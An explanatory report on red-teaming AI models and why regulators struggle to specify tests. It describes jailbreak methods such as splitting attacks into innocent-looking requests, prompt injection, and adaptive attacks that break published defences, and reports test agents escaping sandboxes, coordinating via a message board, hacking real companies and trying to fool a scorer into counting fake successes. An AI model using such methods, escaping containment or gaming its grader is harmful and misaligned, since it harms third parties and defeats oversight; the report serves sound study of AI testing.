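# Red-teaming AI models: why methods remain ad hoc and why regulators struggle to specify tests and acceptable results

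## What red-teaming an AI model involves

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find harmful or unwanted behaviour before malicious users do. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, a hired firm, a government institute or another AI model. They usually try to get past the model's safeguards, which include training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Developers publish red-teaming results alongside their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and lawmakers in China, the European Union and the United States have begun to write red-teaming into rules. Red-teaming still has no common procedure, and few laws state what result is good enough.

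### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, and independent evaluators began playing the attacker against classified systems. After September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams for a different purpose: to argue against the consensus, so that planners would not all miss the same thing.

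AI developers adopted the computer-security version of red-teaming. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

Red-teaming is borrowed from computer security, and the idea fits AI models only loosely. In computer security, a red team tries to gain unauthorised access to a particular network or building, and afterwards everyone can check whether it got in. A language model produces text or takes actions, and whether a given answer counts as a successful attack depends on what the developer forbids, how much the answer would help a criminal, and how much of it the criminal could have found elsewhere. There is no agreed list for settling these questions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*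 reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The dispute was partly about what "jailbreak" means.

### One exercise from start to finish

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent red-teaming exercise with published dates. Because SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, the exercise was set up from the start to test whether the model would help people misuse biology.

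On October 26, 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of its unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One ran without the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology. Another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had everything that the public product would have. By comparing the variants, a tester can work out which layer stops a request, which is impossible with the finished product alone.

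SecureBio then gave the variants its prepared test requests, including a benchmark on screening evasion (in biosecurity, screening usually means the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders). A team looking for jailbreaks would go further by rewording whatever the model refused, inventing an innocent purpose, or splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces.

A person or program must then judge the answers, and even a refusal can be hard to recognise. SecureBio's BioTIER test also counts "soft" refusals, in which the model replies but gives nothing of substance, and uses a jury of AI models to identify them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

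SecureBio delivered its first findings on October 30, four days after getting access. The variant without classifiers rarely refused the screening-evasion requests, although earlier OpenAI models tested in the same condition had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. SecureBio received new launch candidates on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a tester with access only to the public configuration would not have seen the weakness.

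A retest of this kind shows that the developer fixed the vulnerability the testers found, but it is much weaker evidence about other vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one known technique, so it is similarly weak evidence about others. Resistance to jailbreaks also does not carry over reliably from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's account that the company had to adjust the boundaries of what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after it saw jailbreak resistance slip.

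### People, programs and neighbouring kinds of test

In human red-teaming, testers receive a description of what the model must not do and keep prompting it, changing tactics as they go. In automated red-teaming, another model does the prompting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such attacker in some detail. It is a language model without safeguards of its own, instructed to imitate a human red-teamer who wants help with hacking. It may call the target model up to 400 times. When a safeguard blocks a request, the attacker is told and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files with a key that only the attacker can unlock, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

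Automation lets testers make many attempts with little effort. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, outside researchers used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful aims, generating hundreds of thousands of attempts. Many commercial testers now combine automated and manual testing, using programs to cover more cases and people to come up with ideas.

Red-teaming differs from a fixed benchmark in that the model faces an opponent who can adapt. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. For the fixed test, it assembled a set of adversarial prompts and counted how many the model refused. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Part of this gap reflects the choice of prompts, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI describes the older models'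 low scores as expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which partly guards against a high score that reflects only familiarity with the attackers' prompts. In the second test, the attackers could read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. OpenAI gave them n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of them. The result of such a test depends on the attackers' skill and budget as well as the model's resistance, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

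Red-teaming is harder to separate from capability elicitation, which tests how much a model can do when helped to perform its best. Safeguards only get in the way of that test. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 illustrate the difference because they are the same model with different safeguards. To measure capability, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to write working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser, starting from known crashes. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. To measure safeguards, a contracted firm called Trajectory Labs tried to get Fable 5.1 to write attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities, and obtained no complete working attack from that model alone. The tasks were different, so the results can't be compared directly. Both still matter in judging risk, because a weak model may be harmless even with poor safeguards, while a strong one needs very good safeguards.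 People often use the two terms interchangeably, so a sentence such as "we red-teamed the model for biological risk" may refer to either.

### What reviewers of the practice found

That confusion over terms was one of the complaints at a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. Participants acknowledged that there were no best practices for red-teaming an AI model. They generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners disagreed because the word now covers safety testing in which nobody plays an adversary. This evidence comes from a discussion, not a survey of companies, but the participants would probably have known of a shared procedure if one existed.

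The workshop's most useful point was that red-teaming can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot prove that it has none. People still tend to hear "we red-teamed this model" as an assurance that the model is safe. CSET suggested some modest improvements. Testers could attack versions of the model with and without its safeguards to measure the safeguards' effect. They could also record how many characters or words of a prompt have to change before it works on a newer version. Participants of every background wanted companies to disclose more, but companies have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold details, since a full account of how a developer looks for weaknesses could also interest attackers.

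An earlier review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024), reached a similar view after collecting cases from industry and surveying the research literature. It found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, in what they tested, in who attacked and with what resources, and in what decisions followed. It warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to theatre.

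Majumdar and colleagues object that AI developers kept red-teaming's simulated attacks but dropped its critical thinking. In their view, a red team should start work before there is anything to attack, asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do, and should stay with the system through seven stages from inception to retirement. Attacking a finished model is only the small-scale half of the job. Their paper proposes a framework and relies on other people's studies for its claims about current practice. It argues persuasively that a team that prompts a model in isolation will learn little about the harm that arises when the model is connected to email, a payment system and a careless user. But the remedy would make rules harder to draft, because it is easier to imagine a pass mark for resisting jailbreaks than for properly questioning a project's assumptions.

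### Two system cards from the same week

The reviews date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since begun to disclose much more. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. (Newer models followed in November and are described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).) Both companies hired outsiders to attack their safeguards, with hacking as a main concern, and also ran their own automated attacks. Their accounts of this work compare as follows.

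| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Four private organisations, without names | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan |
| Their access | Testing interface with feedback on which stage of the safeguards blocked a request | No description beyond the tasks |
| Their effort | No hours or attempts | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests. 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan: 24 coding scenarios and 200 queries |
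| In-house automated effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion of the work | Up to 400 calls to the target, eight runs per model |
| What counts | A jailbreak that unlocks forbidden behaviour and leaves the model's skill largely intact | Working exploits and universal jailbreaks, with severity rated on four axes |
| Who decides | OpenAI, with the help of a hacking benchmark | Anthropic, after reading transcripts; a program for the in-house attacks |
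| Outsiders' result | No qualifying jailbreak | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs; useful answers to 2 of Gray Swan's 200 queries |

Nobody could tell from this which model is harder to break. A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip, and there is no way to convert it into hours of a skilled person's time. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the computing that the attacking models used.

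How many of the 11 candidate breaks count depends on the definition of a break. When Anthropic reviewed them, it found that one was the finding and patching of a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, and had never shown Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. In one of the four, an attack on the well-known Log4Shell flaw of 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, and it may be right, but all four sessions are breaks if the definition covers any session in which an attacker used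 Fable 5.1 and came away with a working exploit. The testers' own first report counted all 11, and a definition that requires Fable 5.1 to produce the exploit alone would count none.

According to OpenAI's card, the four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI's in-house searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The company then added mitigations for these. The in-house attackers had an enormous computing budget and could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary users cannot. Either advantage might explain the difference. The card does not report how many hours the outside organisations spent or how many attempts they made, so a reader cannot tell how hard they searched.

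Even one company's results are hard to compare over time. Between reports, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated test, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It reran the older models under the new conditions, but an outsider could not have done so. The companies do serious work, but their methods are ad hoc in that each chooses its own attackers, stopping point and definition of success, and reports results in its own units.

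There are at least three possible explanations for why red-teaming remains ad hoc. One is that attackers succeed by trying what nobody wrote down, and developers soon train their models against any published list of attacks, so a fixed procedure would go out of date. Another is that the science of measurement is young. Researchers have not worked out how to compare one attacker's effort with another's, or how to define a jailbreak, and rules must wait until they do. A less charitable explanation is that companies hold the models, choose the testers and decide what counts as a break, and they would gain little from a common measure that might rank them below a rival. All of these may be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the obstacle is the need to keep finding new attacks, a standard can still specify what testers must report, though not everything they should try. If the obstacle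 is immature measurement, time and money ought to help. If the obstacle is the companies' interests, developers will leave even cheap and well-understood improvements unused until somebody requires them.

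## Choosing the harms, the attackers and the version of the system to test

Before a model is attacked, someone has to decide which harms to look for, what kind of attacker to imitate and which version of the product to attack. A developer can make these decisions in private and change them for its next model, but a regulator has to write them down in advance for every company, in words that a court could apply.

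### Agreed and contested harms

Almost nobody thinks a chatbot should help a stranger grow a dangerous pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers. Some requests are open to argument, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask some of the same questions, but even governments that agree on little else could probably agree on a short list of weapons that chatbots should not help with.

Stereotyping and political content are much harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group, or for an essay arguing that a recent election was unfair. Some people would want the model to refuse, others would call the refusal censorship, and a government may object to any response that embarrasses it. More testing doesn't settle this, because testers disagree about which responses are harmful. CSET adds that the testers may not resemble the people a response would hurt, and that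 the test misses harms its organisers overlook.

The organisations that commission tests also worry about different harms. According to CSET, companies selling a product may care most about false answers and illegal content, while national security concerns have driven the testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Organisations with either priority could truthfully report that they had red-teamed a model for safety, even if they had tested for different harms.

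A legislature can avoid some of this by writing narrow rules. CSET suggests that rules about particular audiences or kinds of content, such as sexual images of children, may be easier to pass than general ones. They should also be easier to test against, because criminal codes already define much of that content. China took a broader approach and listed 31 risks in its test standard.

Each developer's usage policy, its published list of what customers may not do, would make a poor legal definition of harm, though using it would avoid the argument over which harms to test. A developer that forbids less would have less to test, so more cautious companies would face harder tests, and two companies could both pass after being tested for different harms.

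Usage policies can also forbid things that are legal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), months of talks with the US Department of War stalled because the company wanted two exceptions to the lawful use of its model: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If a statute defined harm by such exceptions, one part of the government could penalise a company for letting its model do what another part had demanded. Policies also change, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in 2026. A regulator could make better use of a policy by treating it as a promise and testing whether the company keeps it, for example by checking a public claim that a model won't write ransomware.

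### The attacker, and whether success matters

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, for what purpose, and with what skill, access and resources. Without one, the same AI model can both pass and fail. For example, it would probably pass a test in which the attacker is a curious teenager with an ordinary account who wants to break into a server using Log4Shell, a software flaw that came up in the testing of Claude Fable 5.1. The teenager would ask for a working attack, probably get a refusal, say that it is for a school project, get another refusal and give up after an evening.

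Now suppose the attacker is a professional with a budget. An expert can split the attack into requests that look defensive and leave the rest to a weaker model, as the testers at Trajectory Labs did, and can see why a component doesn't work. The same model with the same safeguards fails against this attacker. A law that only required a model to "resist misuse" would let the developer test against the teenager instead.

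Not every test has to imitate the expert, who may not have needed the model. One successful attack is enough to reveal a flaw, but showing that the flaw makes real harm more likely requires comparing what attackers achieve with the model to what they would achieve with a search engine, textbooks and the other models they could use. The difference is called uplift. In hacking, CSET explains, uplift depends on how expert the attackers already are, how they use the model and what sort of network they are attacking, and a test of the model alone can't capture the network. Anthropic was arguing about uplift when it compared the Log4Shell result with what weaker models could do.

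The most worrying attackers are probably those skilled enough to get past the safeguards but not skilled enough to cause the harm without the model. Their number can grow suddenly if an expert publishes a jailbreak that anyone can paste, so a test with novices is misleading unless they may use whatever is circulating online. Uplift studies measure how much the model helps attackers, which matters more than how many flaws it has. But these studies need comparison groups, take time and have to stop well short of a real attack, so a regulator in a hurry will tend to get a count of flaws instead.

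### The version under test

A procedure also has to describe what the testers attack. Several things can change the result:

- The checkpoint, meaning the saved state of the model at one point in its training. A certificate for the early GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested would have described a model that the public never received.
- The safeguards. If a model refuses during a capability test, nobody learns whether it could have done the task. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI counted such refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes. This choice risks overstating what the model can do, which is arguably the safer error.
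- The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the software that runs the model as an agent. After its agents hacked another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked computers outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original when OpenAI replaced its bare test prompts with the prompt and software of its commercial coding product.
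- The tools and the working time. OpenAI gave some of the agents in that test far more room to reason than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings.
- Changes and faults after release. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Anyone who relied on the company's description of its safeguards during those months was relying on a system that differed from the real one.

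Model-level testing attacks the model with as little around it as possible, while system-level testing attacks the finished product, including its prompts, filters, tools and monitoring. The product may be much safer than the model alone, as OpenAI's experiments suggest, but it may also be more dangerous. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, which can fail because of that connection. One such failure is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so testers can't find it if the model they test reads nothing from outside.

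One argument for testing the model itself is that thousands of products may use it, and no regulator could test them all. Model-level testing also shows what danger remains if a filter fails or a thief copies the model. System-level testing covers what people actually use, whereas a result for the bare model may exaggerate or miss the danger they face. A rule could require both kinds of test, but it would have to require separate results for each, because a developer could otherwise quote only the more flattering one.

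### When the tested agents attacked real companies

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that agents in capability tests, running with some safeguards off, had attacked real targets.

OpenAI had the largest case. Its technical report describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known vulnerability. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server running a program called Artifactory. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began probing Artifactory for another way to get a passing score. They found they could leave one another messages there, and from July 8 some used a previously unknown flaw in the program to reach the internet. By July 13, agents had used login credentials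 they found online and further flaws to run code on 41 of the worker machines behind the datasets of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and to copy four private code repositories.

OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 the company discovered that someone or something had taken control of its Artifactory server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents got out again on July 8. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

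The accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make a fake success look genuine. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. METR based its conclusion on about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that its investigators left much of the analysis to AI models, and they warn that those models made mistakes.

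OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but the agent could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding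 that the target was real.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models kept calling their environment a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic (2026) later retracted that description. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

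Meta has disclosed less. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and confirmed that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, which was therefore involved in incidents with all three companies' models.

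### What a rule would have to say about containment

A law that requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities requires them to run a hazardous experiment. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly warned Meta in a letter about the internal use of unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even strictly for testing. If the law sets a deadline but no rules for containment, it could pressure testers into using an unchecked sandbox.

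Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests what a containment clause might require. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. A monitor must be able to end a run that goes out of bounds, and the prompt should forbid the agent from using the internet, not just say that there is none.

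Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for a way around them. METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and identifying those targets can take expert work.

Cutting the internet connection may also make a test less informative. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's view that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access. The company has an interest in defending its methods, but real attackers do work online, so its argument has some merit. Internet access is still dangerous when testers grant it deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave Mythos 5 access and then reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online.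 AISI and OpenAI disclosed new cases in early August, and *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

Monitoring might allow some tests to keep a connection. Anthropic checked its protections against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Either protection would satisfy a clause that required only "monitoring".

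Lawmakers also cannot assume that they will hear about accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. Yet according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which would seem to exclude that attack.

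### Access and time for outside testers

The developer decides what outside testers may examine and for how long. Testers who have only the public interface learn only what a customer can get. They can measure capability if they are given a version without refusals or filters. If they have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they could retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or study its internal activity. They can use internal records, such as transcripts, logs and training data, to find out what the model did before they arrived and how it may have learned to do it.

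METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much these terms matter, although it followed an incident and was not a pre-release test. OpenAI planned to give the investigators two days on its premises and eventually gave them six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts and learned that it was an agent's name. One agent with that name had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

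OpenAI had closed off access to the main model, so the investigators couldn't query it or, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, rerun it with altered evidence. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search for it themselves. The agreed questions didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are marked.

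METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But both companies agreed to their investigations voluntarily, and a developer can refuse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. In the United States, the team at the federal government's AI testing centre had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), by the centre's founder.

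A rule that guaranteed outside testers a certain number of days would help, but days are a poor measure of access. During METR's first visit, the investigators could process 40 million tokens (small units of text) per minute with OpenAI's model, and by the last visit they could process 400 million. Filters against hacking also blocked some of their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters. A useful rule would have to cover the time, the version of the model, the computing capacity and the right to request records. Developers would have a legitimate reason to resist the most generous terms, because every outside tester with an unfiltered model is another place where containment can fail, as it did at Irregular.

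## Choosing attack methods and deciding how long to attack

Testers have to decide where to get their attacks and when to stop. The attacks can come from a fixed set of prompts, specialists, a crowd competing for prizes, outsiders answering a developer's bounty, or another AI model. The same model can look nearly unbreakable against attacks from one source and weak against those from another.

### Fixed prompt sets

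Fixed prompt sets require the fewest resources and are the easiest to repeat. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) selected 25 templates from a published collection of 560 attacks, all conversations in which the user hides a harmful aim. It automated the attacks with the help of one language model and used a second, which was right 92% of the time, to judge the answers. All nine recent models it tested were vulnerable to varying degrees. The software is public, so another team could run the same 25 cases and compare results.

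A fixed set of attacks finds weaknesses that somebody has already described, so it is useful for checking that old fixes still work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company retests the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs a new round with its latest automated attackers. On OpenAI's collection of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

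But fixed sets of attacks make new defences look stronger than they are, because developers can tune a filter until it blocks every published item. The sets also consist of older attacks that worked against earlier models. Real attackers can go beyond the list, so a filter that blocks everything on it may stop few of the attacks people invent later.

Whether attackers can send one message or several can change which model looks safer. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attack success rates for 15 models when attackers could send only one message and when they could continue the conversation. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the testers judged an attack to have achieved. When attackers could continue the conversation, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell for three Amazon models. Cisco sells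 AI security products and has some interest in alarming results, but that wouldn't explain why the rates rose for some models and fell for others.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how much difference this makes. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

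Their automated attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring the responses, keeping the most promising candidates and revising them. In one version, a language model rewrote the candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another version trained the attacking model during the attack, after giving it the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

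| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two, 96–98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
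| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0–28% | 71% for PIGuard, 90–94% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero for Data Sentinel, 0% for MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 89% for MELON |

The figures for the filters and MELON come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the low figures come from the papers that introduced the defences, and the researchers got the rest by running a benchmark's standard attacks.

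Knowing how a defence worked made it easier to break. The defence MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares the two runs. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of this design and in 95% with it.

These percentages should not be applied to a whole commercial product, which may combine several layers of defence with account monitoring. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against comparing the results. Their search also worked less well on some models than on others. It succeeded only 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, although they expect a larger budget would raise this. The study is still strong evidence that a near-zero result on a fixed set is worth very little, because a defence can achieve one and then fail almost every time against an attacker who has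 studied it.

Adaptive attacks are hard to specify in a rule. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. A less able team, or one paid by the developer, might choose a weak attack and truthfully report that the defence had held. A regulator could require testers to read the defence's documentation and try to get round it, but the result would still depend on the testers' skill.

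### Crowds, specialists and bounties

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections, watched how the agent responded and tried again. Together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the automated search attempted, the crowd broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The crowd had the advantage of numbers, because the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

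A crowd is therefore good at finding out whether a model can be broken, but much worse at measuring how easily. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and 23.8% succeeded when the organisers added the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have weakened the model, so the two versions probably faced attackers of different skill and persistence. Prizes also affect where participants direct their effort. This competition paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which gave participants a reason to trim attacks that already worked. Another team could copy the rules and prizes but would attract different participants.

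Specialists cost more per hour than crowd workers, but a crowd can't easily replace them on dangerous subjects. Few organisations would ask hundreds of strangers to extract weapons recipes from a model, and most of those strangers couldn't tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. A specialist can, and knows what to ask next when the model gives half an answer. But a small team will miss attacks that none of its members would think of. A second team may be able to use the first team's notes to replay the attacks that worked, but not to repeat the search that led to them.

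A developer that offers a bounty pays outsiders for successful jailbreaks but not for failed attempts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. To join the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, researchers must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

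Barton-Cooper is not neutral, having once reported a jailbreak for chemical weapons to SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply, but he and Gleave quote the companies' own terms. Those terms limit what a bounty can prove. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or few capable people may have signed up. Outsiders can't tell which unless the developer publishes how many people took part, how many hours they spent and what they found, because participants have signed away their right to publish this themselves. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking in Claude Fable 5 has much more open terms. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement and may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay.

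### AI attackers

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. It trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for ignoring the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. Few other organisations could repeat this training, because it took roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models.

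To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write its own. It succeeded in far more scenarios than the human participants had. Its attacks also got a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The researchers caution that people may still come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

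OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The trained model resisted all the human attacks from the competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for similar scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. OpenAI had also excluded GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, from the training. On these, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although scoring errors account for some of the failures. A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures as its model's resistance to prompt injection.

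Studies that compare people with machines can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. That analysis compared the success rates of two ways of working, and people who know how to automate an attack may also be better attackers. People outperformed automation in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which compared one automated search with the best result from a whole crowd.

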